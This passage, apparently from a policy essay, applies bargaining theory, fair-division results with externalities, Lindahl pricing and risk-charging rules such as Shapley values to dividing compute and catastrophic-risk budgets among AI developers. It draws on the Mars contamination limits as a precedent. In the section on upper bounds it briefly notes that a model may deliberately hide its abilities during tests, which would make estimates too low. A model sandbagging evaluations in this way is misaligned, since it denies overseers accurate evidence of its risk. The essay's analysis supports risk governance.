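The cancellation assumes that disaster hurts both players equally and that each player expects the other to deploy if it does not. If neither deployed and both got zero, they would jointly avoid a loss of 50, or 130 if D were 400. D therefore adds to the gains from an agreement even though it has no effect on the race. Tan nevertheless expects voluntary pauses to fail because each player would still have an incentive to deploy first. Promising the follower about 44% of the prize would remove the suicide region in this example.

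### Who fears disaster least

Tan leaves unequal harm to later work, but it matters a great deal for the division. Suppose a cautious developer and a bold one would each get 50 units of compute in a race. The cautious one counts a disaster as a loss of 300 units and the bold one as a loss of 100. An agreement would remove the risk and divide the same 100 units:

| Risk of disaster in a race | Cautious developer's fallback | Bold developer's fallback | Joint gain from agreement | Cautious developer's share | Bold developer's share |
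|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 20% | −10 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 70 |

A higher risk makes the agreement more valuable, but it also makes the terms worse for the cautious developer. If the bold developer expects an agreement, it gains from making the race look more dangerous. Both developers also have a reason to hide how much they fear a disaster.

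Fear of ordinary losses has a similar effect. Suppose two developers divide 100 units, and one has linear preferences while the other's utility is the square root of its compute. The second would accept a guaranteed 25 units instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing. Nash's solution gives that developer only 33.3 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 38.2. Kıbrıs reports that under Nash's rule, a party always does best by pretending to be as unafraid of risk as its known preferences allow. If both parties do this when dividing a single good, they get equal shares.

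An opposing effect can push the parties towards an even split. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. A leading developer with a profitable business might therefore be more anxious to avoid a breakdown than its larger fallback suggests.

The parties' fallback if talks fail can also change as they make progress. Sákovics and co-authors describe bargaining as a series of partial agreements, each reflecting the parties' relative power in the conflict that would follow without it. If developers first agreed to rule out the most dangerous training runs, boldness might give a developer less of an advantage in later talks about compute.

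### A fair division or a forecast

Nash presented the solution both as what rational parties should expect and as a fair bargain. Kıbrıs distinguishes two corresponding uses, predicting what negotiators will do and advising an arbitrator. Binmore and colleagues use it only for prediction, and write that their theory contributes little to the question of what a just agreement would be.

There is a good case for calling a bargained split fair when each party has a right to keep what it would have without a deal. If three developers already own 50, 20 and 10 units of compute and agree to a split of 56.7, 26.7 and 16.7, no one loses anything and they share the gains equally. Nash's original model covers only cases of this kind, because it assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent.

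That assumption fails in a race, where the bold developer gets 70 units partly because it can expose the cautious one to a disaster. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to threats. As Binmore and colleagues describe the model, each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. Those threats set the fallback point from which the parties bargain, so a party can benefit from a threat it never has to carry out.

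The model requires binding threats, which are hard to make in practice. A developer that threatened to abandon its safety precautions would endanger itself too, so its rivals might not believe it. Even a credible threat does not create a claim to more compute. People outside the negotiation, who have no veto, would also bear much of the risk.

An arbitrator could start from a fairer fallback, such as equal division. In the example with 100 units, each of the three developers would then get 33.3, and the one that could have 50 on its own would walk away. Without an authority to make it stay, the division has to reflect its power to leave. Nash's solution can therefore help forecast what rivals might accept, but the resulting division is fair only if the fallback is fair, which depends on rules about who is entitled to what at the start.

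### Private information

The models so far predict that informed, rational parties will usually find an agreement that benefits them all. But developers know things about their own plans, finances and systems that their rivals do not. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller of a single object who each know only their own valuation. They proved that, in general, no voluntary procedure can ensure every worthwhile trade takes place without an outside subsidy.

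Suppose one developer might sell a block of compute to another, and each privately values it at between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. They submit sealed bids and trade at the average of the two bids if the buyer's is higher than the seller's. Binmore and colleagues report an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 25 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 8.3. A seller who values the block at 40 asks for 51.7, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers 48.3. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 50.

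In this equilibrium, the two parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the less valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains. No other voluntary procedure does better on average without a subsidy.

Later work makes the problem look more manageable in some cases. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the usual assumption that a party's value for money does not depend on how much it has or on whether it gets the object. They found that fully efficient trade is then often possible if private information does not affect the parties' utilities too strongly. Figueroa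 (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, studies negotiations over two assets and treats their initial ownership as a main factor. Training and inference compute could be two such assets.

Private information can also delay an agreement that the parties eventually reach. In one model that Binmore and colleagues discuss, a party is either weak, meaning that delay harms it a lot, or strong. A weak party accepts a bad offer immediately, while a strong party refuses and shows its strength by waiting longer than a weak party would find worthwhile. Developers who used delay in this way would be racing in the meantime, so each month of delay would add to the risk that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

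## When one developer's share harms another

Delay is dangerous because developers affect one another while they negotiate. The envy tests and the efficiency proof for markets assume that each party cares only about its own share, so they leave out these effects. Economists call an effect of one party's share or activity on another party's utility an externality, and AI developers face at least two. Competitive harm is the profit or influence that a developer loses when a rival gets more compute, and it depends mainly on how the developers divide the total. Shared danger is the chance that a rival's system causes an accident that hurts everyone, which depends mainly on how large the total is.

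### Shares and totals

Suppose developers A and B divide 100 units of compute, and each has a utility equal to its own share minus the other's. With 60 units for A and 40 for B, A's utility is 20 and B's is −20. With 50 each, both get zero. The utilities add up to zero under every division, so one developer can gain only if the other loses. Even leaving all the compute unused is therefore Pareto efficient, and there are no gains from trade for a bargaining solution to divide.

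Now add a risk of catastrophe that rises by 0.1 percentage points with each unit in use, and suppose that each developer counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100:

| A's share | B's share | Total | Risk | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 10% | −10 | −10 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 5% | −5 | −5 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 10% | 10 | −30 |
| 35 | 15 | 50 | 5% | 15 | −25 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 5% | 5 | −15 |

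At any fixed total, the developers still disagree completely about the shares. But if each gives up 25 units, both gain 5. Neither would do so alone, because a developer that gives up one unit loses a benefit of 1 and reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by only 0.1.

The developers can also disagree about how to cut their shares. If the shares start at 60 and 40 units, cutting each by 25 preserves A's lead and benefits both developers. Halving both shares reduces the risk by the same amount but also halves A's lead, and A's utility falls from 10 to 5. A developer that cares about its lead might therefore reject a uniform percentage cut that its smaller rival prefers.

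### Envy as a wish to change places

When A considers taking B's share, it must also consider what B would do with A's. *Fairness and externalities* (Velez, 2016) therefore returns to Foley's original test, in which people imagine changing places. A envies B if A would prefer that the two of them swap shares while everyone else keeps theirs.

Suppose A has cluster 2 and B has cluster 1. A gets 4 from using cluster 2 and would get 5 from using cluster 1. B's use of cluster 1 lowers A's utility by 1, and B's use of cluster 2 would lower it by 3. A's utility is now 4 − 1 = 3, and after a swap it would be 5 − 3 = 2. So A does not envy B in the new sense, even though it would rather use B's cluster than its own.

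The comparison depends only on how much better off A is when it holds a cluster than when B holds it. That difference is 6 for cluster 1 and 7 for cluster 2. It could be quite different with C in place of B, so A may value the same cluster differently depending on which developer it compares itself with.

If all units of compute are alike, equal division passes this test whatever the externalities, because swapping identical shares changes nothing. Shares of 50 and 50 pass, and so do shares of 25 and 25, so the test can't be used to choose the total. It also doesn't cover a party's concerns about who holds the shares it doesn't want for itself. A might not envy B or C, yet still want them to swap shares because B is careless and C is careful.

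In *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang call a division swap-stable if no party would prefer that any two parties swap shares. They proved that a swap-stable division of a divisible resource exists if the parties' values vary continuously along it, and that it requires at most (n − 1)n² cuts, or 100 for five developers. Their model excludes harmful externalities, but this is a minor restriction because adding the same amount to a developer's value for a stretch of compute time, whoever gets it, can make every value positive without changing how that developer compares swaps.

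Finding such a division is harder. Even for two parties, no finite procedure can guarantee finding one if it can only ask how much a stretch is worth to one party when a given party holds it. The difficulty comes from this limit on the questions, since divide-and-choose would still work if A could say directly where to cut so that it would not mind which part B took.

### Whole clusters

For whole clusters, the usual weaker test is envy-freeness up to one item. With externalities, this means that A would no longer wish to swap with B if some single item were removed from either of their shares. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) proved that two parties can always meet this test. Three parties can too, if each assigns a value of 1 or 0 to every combination of an item and a recipient, and nobody would rather see an item go to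 someone else. *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2024) conjectured that 1-or-0 values are enough for any number of parties.

In January 2026, *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) disproved this conjecture. It showed that a fast procedure can always find a division that is envy-free up to a number of items on the order of √n, where n is the number of parties, and that in some cases no division does substantially better. With four times as many parties, a party may have to overlook about twice as many items. The conjecture can fail even if no party would rather see an item go to someone else than receive it. With richer values, it can also fail when the externalities all come from one party's holdings, as they might if every developer feared the same rival.

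The proof of the guarantee turns each party's comparison with each other party into four measures of the items. Two count the most important items that the party would want or want to avoid, and two add up the value of the rest. Discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly one can split a set by many measures at once, then gives n bundles that each contain an equal part of every relevant measure, to within a margin on the order of √n.

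To show that this is the best possible guarantee, Connor and colleagues paired most of the parties so that the two in each pair had opposite views about a set of items. A division with little envy would have to give the remaining party very close to 1/n of each of these sets. For some collections of sets, every bundle misses that target by on the order of √n.

These results say very little about a handful of developers. The explicit lower bound on the number of items is

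√((n − 1)/2 − 1) / 96,

which is about 0.01 for five parties and exceeds 1 only when there are more than 18,435. Connor and colleagues leave open how many parties it takes for the one-item test to fail. But nobody has proved that five developers can always meet it either, and the general guarantee does not help them. The number of items it allows for in the proof is never below 14, so any division of six clusters would satisfy it.

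Round-robin picking still works when competitive harm is simple, as a general result by Deligkas and colleagues implies. Suppose that whenever B gets a cluster, A loses half of what it would have gained from having it. Holding any cluster instead of leaving it to B is then worth 1.5 times A's ordinary value for it, so A wants to swap exactly when it would envy B in the ordinary sense. Problems arise when the harm depends on which developer gets which cluster.

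The stricter test, envy-freeness up to any item, can already fail for three developers. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, there are seven items, which could be six ordinary clusters and a special one. Each developer is 5 better off holding an ordinary cluster than if a rival held it. A is 1 better off holding the special cluster than if either rival did. B is 8 better off holding it than if A did, and 24 better off than if C did. C's position mirrors B's. No division passes:

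- *A gets the special cluster.* If A also has an ordinary cluster, B and C each need at least one more ordinary cluster than A. A can then have at most one, and somebody has at least three. A would envy that developer even after the removal of an ordinary cluster.
- *B gets the special cluster and at least one ordinary one.* C needs at least four more ordinary clusters than B. This leaves B with one, C with five and A with none, so A envies C.
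- *B gets only the special cluster.* A can have at most two ordinary clusters without breaking the test for B. C then has at least four, and A envies C.

The same arguments apply if C gets the special cluster. Without externalities, three such developers would always have a division that passes. With externalities, it is computationally hard in general to decide whether a passing division exists, even with three developers, though it is not hard when there are only a few clusters.

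### Markets and foreclosure

When developers care about one another's shares, a market with equal budgets can leave all of them worse off than if they had no compute. Suppose A and B each have a utility equal to their own share minus twice the other's. With one token each, they each buy 50 units and end up with a utility of −50. If neither bought anything, both would have a utility of zero. Each buys anyway because, at given prices and with the other's share fixed, more compute always raises its own utility.

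This case resembles the "Hateful Society" in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009). The paper shows that buyers who take prices as given act as if they were selfish whenever their ranking of their own possible shares does not depend on what others hold. Under those conditions, a developer's purchases would not reveal whether it fears its rivals.

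The severity of this problem depends on the strength of the externality. If each of n developers loses k for every unit that any other developer holds, giving everybody one more unit changes each one's utility by 1 − k(n − 1). Extra compute can therefore benefit everyone if k is below 1 with two developers, or below a quarter with five. Dufwenberg and colleagues call the general condition social monotonicity, which requires that any extra resources can be divided so that everyone gains. When it holds, the market can reach any efficient division if budgets are suitably redistributed, but it may still be inefficient with the existing budgets.

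Velez gives a more reassuring result for parties who each receive one object and some money. If a dollar affects its recipient more than it affects everyone else combined, and there is enough money, then there are divisions in which no party wants to swap with another, and all such divisions are efficient. This result covers moderate rivalry but not a training run whose risks to others outweigh its value to the developer.

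Large developers also have a reason to buy compute just to keep it from a rival, a practice known as foreclosure. Suppose a block of compute is worth 5 to A and 20 to B, and B would use it to launch a product that cuts A's profit by 18. A will then pay up to 23 for the block and outbid B. The two companies together earn more than if B had bought it, but customers lose a competing product, and the compute goes to the developer with less use for it.

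Equal token budgets make a developer give up more of its own utility to foreclose a rival. In the earlier market with three developers, A could try to hurt C by spending its whole token on inference compute, which C needs. This would lower C's utility from 200 to 150 but A's own from 200 to 50, so A would do it only if it valued each unit of C's loss at more than three times a unit of its own utility.

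Pollution markets offer a precedent. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes Misiolek and Elder's 1989 argument that a large company may buy more permits, or sell fewer, to raise its competitors' costs. Kolstad and Wolak argued that electricity companies used California's market for nitrogen oxide permits to increase their power over electricity prices.

Montero doubts that foreclosure is easy to detect from trading records. In a numerical example, a large company that exploits its power over both permits and products trades the same number of permits as it would under perfect competition. It wants to withhold permits from its rivals, but it also restricts its own output to keep product prices high, so it needs fewer permits. Selling permits is also more attractive because rivals use the extra permits to expand, so the permit price falls less. These effects cancel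 exactly in the example but need not elsewhere.

### The total as a public good

A lower total reduces the risk for every developer, including those that give up nothing. Economists call something that everyone enjoys in the same amount a public good. To see how developers could choose the total, set competitive harm aside for a moment. Suppose A and B have 50 units each and value each unit at 1. The risk of catastrophe is the square of the total divided by 100,000, and A counts a catastrophe as a loss of 375 and B as a loss of 250. The table shows what each would gain from reducing the total by one more unit:

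| Total | Risk | A's gain | B's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 8.1% | 0.675 | 0.45 | 1.125 |
| 80 | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 4.9% | 0.525 | 0.35 | 0.875 |

Neither developer would give up a unit alone, because the unit is worth 1 and the reduction in risk is worth less than 1 to either of them. Together, they gain from every cut until the total reaches 80. But if they had to make equal cuts, A would want to go down to 66.7 and B would not want to cut at all.

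The solution named after the economist Erik Lindahl sets each party's share of the cost of a public good so that everyone wants the same amount of it. Here, A gives up 0.6 units and B gives up 0.4 for each unit of reduction. Both then want a total of 80, so A gives up 12 units and B gives up 8, leaving them with 38 and 42. A's utility, net of the expected loss from a catastrophe, rises from 12.5 to 14, and B's rises from 25 to 26.

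Adding competitive harm lowers the total that maximizes combined utility. If each developer also lost 0.2 utility for every unit its rival held, that total would be 64. Each would benefit from the other's cut through both lower risk and weaker competition. A would also mind B's larger share more.

Lindahl prices depend on how much each developer fears a catastrophe, so both have a reason to understate their concern. If B is honest, A does best by claiming a loss of about 333 instead of 375. The total is then 85.7, A's utility rises to 14.3 and B's falls to 25.5. If each developer makes the claim that is best for it given the other's, A claims about 350, B claims about 209, and the total settles at 89.4. With five identical developers who have the same combined concern, the total would settle at 95.4, because most of the benefit from each developer's honesty would go to the others.

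Recent work on computing Lindahl equilibria mostly avoids this problem by fixing the total in advance. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2026) studies how to divide a given budget among several public goods. Suppose A and B each put 50 into a safety fund. A values each unit spent on audits at 3 and each unit spent on research at 1, and B has the opposite values. In equilibrium, they spend 50 on each project, and A pays three-quarters of the cost of audits and a quarter of the cost of research. No group of contributors could take back its money and spend it in a way that all its members preferred.

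If every project can absorb any amount of money, the Lindahl equilibrium maximises the product of the parties' utilities. The parties can find it by proportional-response bidding, and Kroer and Peters prove that the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. If projects can absorb only limited amounts, maximising the product no longer gives a Lindahl equilibrium, and for years nobody knew how to compute one efficiently. Kroer and Peters found a convex programme that does, and standard software can solve it even for large cases.

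Suppose two developers, A and B, must choose which of two risky projects to allow. Project 1 would cause A 1 unit of harm and B none, while project 2 would cause A 0.5 units and B 1. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a Lindahl equilibrium can be unfair when every option is harmful. The only equilibrium in which both developers bear some harm is to choose project 2 with certainty, which is the worst outcome for B. A coin toss between the projects would give A an expected harm of 0.75 and B an expected harm of 0.5.

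The usual test for such an outcome is also unavailable. With public goods, one can ask whether a group would do better by taking its share of the budget and acting alone, but a group that chooses a danger on its own imposes it on everyone else. Cookson and colleagues therefore propose a test in which a group controls the decision only with a probability equal to its share of the parties, and assumes the worst for itself otherwise. A rule that first converts costs into benefits always passes this test. In the example, such a rule could not choose project 2 for certain, because B's expected cost could be no higher than 0.5.

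## What a risk budget measures

Developers can create very different amounts of risk with the same amount of compute, which is the main reason for limiting risk directly. The examples in the last section assumed that everyone knows how risk rises with compute, in which case a cap on compute would also cap risk.

### Four kinds of limit

A risk budget caps the estimated probability of a catastrophe, so the parties have to agree on which events count as a catastrophe, how long the budget period lasts and whose estimate to use.

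Several other limits sound similar. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds for compute, capability and risk. The table compares a compute cap and a risk budget with the two kinds of threshold that apply to single models:

| Limit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Processing that all parties use | 100 units a year for five developers |
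| Capability threshold | What one model can do | Extra safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Risk threshold | Estimated risk from one model or decision | No release that adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe |
| Risk budget | Estimated risk from everything the parties do in the period | 1% a year for five developers |

A risk threshold does not limit how many models can meet it. Twenty releases at 0.1 points each would all be acceptable, yet together they would add about 2 points. Aviation uses a similar threshold. Koessler and colleagues report that American rules cap the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet with 10,000 aircraft always in the air would fly a billion hours in about 11 years, and a larger fleet would take less time.

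### Adding up risks

The simplest way to run a risk budget is to subtract each activity's risk from what is left. A global system of "risk contracts" could do this by giving everyone alive a tiny initial allowance, such as 10⁻¹⁵, and requiring anyone planning a dangerous experiment to acquire enough allowances to cover its risk. Eight billion people would have a joint budget of eight in a million. That figure is arbitrary, and choosing a better one would require weighing the benefits of dangerous activities against their risks.

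Subtracting each risk from a budget substantially overstates the total risk when the risks are large. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver and spins the cylinder before every pull. Seven pulls use 7/6 of a budget of 1, but no probability can exceed 1. The true chance of death is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or 72%. The amount subtracted also depends on how the player describes the game. If the seven pulls count as a single game, they use only 0.72 of the budget. A developer could likewise use less of its budget by calling a series of training runs one project.

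Simple addition is nearly exact for small risks. If ten independent runs each carry a 0.01% risk, the sum is 0.1% and the true figure is 0.09996%. The error is larger for the much higher risks in some AI proposals. If five companies each used the full 1% a month that Lifland and colleagues suggest as a ceiling, a year's risks would add up to 60%, but the true figure would be 45% if the risks were independent.

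The repair is to charge −ln(1 − r) for an activity with risk r, where ln is the natural logarithm. The chances of surviving independent risks multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

−ln[(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)] = −ln(1 − r₁) − ln(1 − r₂).

One pull now counts as 0.182 and seven pulls count as 1.276, the same as a single game with a 72% chance of death. To divide a joint limit of 10% equally among five developers, the parties would split −ln 0.9, or 0.105, into five shares of 0.021. Each developer could then take a risk of 2.09%, slightly more than the 2% that simple division would allow.

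### Whether survival renews the budget

A second objection is that survivors have lost nothing. Someone who drives to the cinema takes a small risk of dying, but once safely home, they still have a whole future left to risk. Likewise, a world that has survived a dangerous training run still has its entire future. On this view, a shrinking budget makes people too cautious, and they should take any risk whose benefits outweigh it.

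The argument for a risk budget is that a charge records how much of the possible future an activity put at risk when someone decided to do it, so the charge stands even if no harm follows. Letting each party weigh risks and benefits separately also fails when many act independently. If a thousand parties each accepted a 1-in-1,000 risk of global catastrophe for a huge private gain, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%.

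A risk budget is a commitment made at the start of a period about the whole of that period. Surviving a risk therefore does not renew the budget, although the objection is right that past risks do not reduce a survivor's future chances. If survival did renew it, the budget would renew whenever anyone was left to use it, and it would limit nothing.

Safe runs can still change the estimated risk of the next run. Suppose a design is equally likely to carry a 2% risk per run or none at all, so the first run has a 1% risk. After 50 safe runs, the design is more likely to be harmless, and the risk of the next run is about 0.53%. The amount deducted from the budget for that run should fall accordingly, but the deductions for earlier runs should stand.

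The length of the period matters too. A ceiling of 1% a month renews every month, so a company that always used it in full would have an even chance of causing a catastrophe within 69 months. A budget for all time has to cover every later generation of AI. Suppose each system uses half of the remaining budget and leaves the rest for its successor, and each unit of safety work halves a system's risk. Each generation then needs one more unit than the one before. If the first needs one unit, ten generations need 55 units in total and twenty need 210.

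### Linked risks

So far the risks have been independent. If developers A and B each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their systems have unrelated flaws, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. If the danger is instead a flaw in shared software that would affect both or neither, that chance is only 1%. Adding the two risks gives 2% in either case, which is a safe upper limit but leaves half the budget unused when the flaw is shared.

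Space scientists faced this problem when they tried to protect Mars from Earth's microbes. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) recounts that in 1969 the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) set a limit of one in a thousand on the probability of contaminating a planet during the period of biological exploration. Planners estimated a mission's risk by multiplying the number of microbes they expected it to release by the chance that any one would survive and spread.

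Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, objected that this treats the microbes' fates as independent. If each microbe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of thriving, releasing 1,000 gives a risk of about 10%. But perhaps the only uncertainty is whether Mars can support such life. Then either all of them could thrive or none could, and the risk stays at 1 in 10,000 however many arrive.

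They compared the problem to tossing a tack that can land "heads" or "tails". Three people might all give heads an even chance on one toss and still disagree about the chance of ten heads in a row. Someone who knows the tack is fair would say 0.1%. Someone who knows it always lands the same way, but not which way, would say 50%. Someone who thinks every possible bias is equally likely would say 9%. Similarly, developers could agree on each company's risk and still disagree about the total risk.

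Risks can also compound. In the last section's example, the risk was the square of total compute divided by 100,000. If A uses 60 units and B uses 40, A alone would create a risk of 3.6% and B alone 1.6%, but together they create a risk of 10%. Adding the separate assessments would give 5.2%, which is 4.8 percentage points too low.

### Charging each developer

The charges to a shared budget need to add up to the joint risk. One method charges each developer for the risk it adds to everyone else's. If developers A and B share a flaw, neither adds any risk because the other already has the flaw. Their charges would therefore total zero, even with a joint risk of 1%.

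Charging developers in order of arrival does add up, but the first would pay 1% and the second nothing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, removes the advantage of arriving late by averaging over every possible order:

| Case | A alone | B alone | Joint risk | A's charge | B's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Independent flaws | 1% | 1% | 1.99% | 0.995% | 0.995% |
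| Compounding risk, 60 and 40 units | 3.6% | 1.6% | 10% | 6% | 4% |

In the last row, A adds 3.6 points if it comes first and 8.4 if it comes second, for an average of 6.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule under which the charges add up to the total, parties that always add the same amount are charged the same, a party that never adds anything is charged nothing, and the charges for two separate risks can be worked out separately and then added. These properties are attractive, but applying the rule takes a great deal of information. Five developers would need 31 estimates, one for each possible group of them, including each developer alone, and most of those groups would be hypothetical. The rule also ignores fault, so a developer that created a flaw is charged the same as one that unknowingly copied it.

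Banks often use a different method, Euler allocation, to divide the risk of a portfolio among their trading desks. With xᵢ for the size of desk i's position and R for total risk, the desk's charge is

xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ,

its size multiplied by the rate at which total risk rises as it grows. Suppose two desks have unrelated losses with standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million. The combined figure is √(3² + 4²) = $5 million, and the charges are $1.8 million and $3.2 million.

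The charges add up to the bank's total risk because doubling both positions would double that risk. Catastrophic risk may not scale this way. In the compounding example, one more unit of compute adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, so A's charge would be 12% and B's would be 8%. Together they total 20%, twice the joint risk of 10%. Halving both charges gives the Shapley figures, but only because doubling compute in this example exactly quadruples the risk. Euler allocation needs no estimates for hypothetical groups and shows each developer how much a small cut would help, but it is little use for a flaw that is either present or absent.

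### Risk relative to competitors

Some AI companies already judge their risk by how much they add to the risk from other developers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that as of October 2025, at least six companies' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. OpenAI's policy had a similar provision but required OpenAI's safeguards to remain stronger than the other developer's.

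If a terrorist can already get help from one model, a second model with the same abilities and the same flaw may add little risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. The argument is weaker still for loss of control, where adding a second model with the same 1% risk as the first could double the total. Small increases also add up. If five companies each make four changes that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total rises by 2 points.

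A similar argument about contaminating Mars took place in the United States during the space race. In 1967, *Planetary Contamination II* argued that no American precautions could bring the risk below the level that Soviet missions had already created. It proposed limiting the risk from American missions to a fraction of the risk from Soviet ones. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) replied to this paper and another, arguing that anyone who wanted looser standards bore the burden of proof. It also rejected treating a 1% risk as zero when the stakes were very high.

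Shapley charges would address the companies' argument more directly. A developer that matched a careless rival's flaw would be charged for half of the joint risk, even if it added nothing to that risk.

### Estimating the risk

The Mars limit is a rare case of rival nations sharing a risk budget. *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (Tennen, 2002) explains that each nation received a fraction of the permitted probability and divided it among its missions, although the limits were not legally binding. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* describes how a quarantine authority in the American programme gave each mission an allowance that reflected the different risks of landers, orbiters and flybys.

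The arithmetic depended on the probability that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. According to the National Research Council, estimates of that probability varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. The rivals had agreed on a budget and a way of sharing it, but they never had a reliable estimate of how much of it each mission used. In 1984 COSPAR abandoned the overall limit and adopted categories based on a mission's type and destination.

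The most developed methods for measuring AI risk estimate ordinary damage better than catastrophe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025) break a harmful scenario into steps and ask experts for a range of values for each. They link those values to AI benchmark scores and run thousands of random simulations to get a distribution of outcomes. Suppose 20 groups each attempt 10 cyberattacks a year, and an attack has three steps with success rates of 80%, 50% and 25%. About 20 attacks succeed, and if each does $5 million in damage, the total is $100 million. If AI raises the last success rate to 50%, the expected damage doubles to $200 million.

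*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine detailed models of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not produce a figure for total risk, probably underestimates extreme losses, and has been tested thoroughly only on cyberattacks. They also leave out some links between the numbers, such as the likelihood that more attackers will try when success becomes easier.

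Catastrophic risks are harder to measure because, as *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out, analysts have not thought of many of the possible disasters and so have no complete list of events to assign probabilities to. It suggests having one group write detailed scenarios and another independently estimate their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from expert judgement and revising it as test results come in. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as still at an early stage.

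Current risk estimates can help developers find weak points and compare safeguards, but they are too uncertain to settle a dispute over who has used 0.2% of a budget and who has used 0.3%. A budget would also reward low estimates, since a developer that halved its estimated risk could do twice as much. Koessler and colleagues recognise that risk thresholds create this incentive, and they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

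### Upper bounds

One could reply that an upper bound on the risk is enough. Suppose 1% of an AI system's code changes contain a dangerous error and each automatic checker misses one error in ten. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that a change contains a dangerous error that all three of them miss is 0.001%. Engineers use calculations like this to decide how many backup components a rocket needs.

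The bound holds only if the checkers fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that all the checkers share a blind spot, the risk with three checkers is about 0.011%, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.01%. Murray and colleagues describe a similar weakness in AI testing. If tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately hides them, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

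Honest upper bounds can also use up a budget quickly. Five developers might each have a true risk of 0.1% but only be able to prove that it is below 1%. Together they would fill a budget of 5%. This at least gives them a reason to invest in better evidence, because a developer that can prove a smaller upper bound has room to do more.

### Compute as a stand-in

Compute is much easier to measure than risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, outsiders can verify it, and cutting it generally makes a model less capable. But the paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it only to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main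 training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

A compute quota also gives a developer no credit for being careful. Suppose B's work carries twice as much risk per unit of compute as A's, and risk rises in proportion to compute. If they split 100 units of compute equally, B creates two-thirds of the risk. For each to create the same risk, A would get 66.7 units and B 33.3. The parties could adjust quotas for each developer's safety record, but they would then have to agree on how dangerous each developer's work is, and compute quotas were supposed to avoid the need for that estimate.

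### A budget that works

Engineers already divide one kind of risk budget, for privacy loss, among machine-learning jobs. A model trained on personal data can leak information about the people in the data. Differential privacy limits the leak by adding random noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. If two jobs use the same data, their factors multiply, so their ε values add, because logarithms turn products into sums, as with −ln(1 − r).

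Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, built a scheduler that divides a fixed privacy budget, ε, among jobs. They had to modify dominant resource fairness because a job releases its processor when it ends but permanently uses up its share of the privacy budget. The unmodified rule could allocate the whole budget to the jobs that came first.

Their rule, dominant private block fairness, divides the data into blocks, such as one for each day, and gives every block the same budget:

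1. Each of the first N jobs to request a block releases 1/N of that block's budget.
2. The scheduler ranks waiting jobs by the largest fraction of any block's budget they request, with the smallest first. It breaks ties by comparing the next-largest fraction.
3. It gives a job everything it requested or nothing, then moves to the next.

In their example, three jobs arrive in turn, and each releases one unit in each of two blocks:

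| New job | Its request | Budget available | Decision | Budget left |
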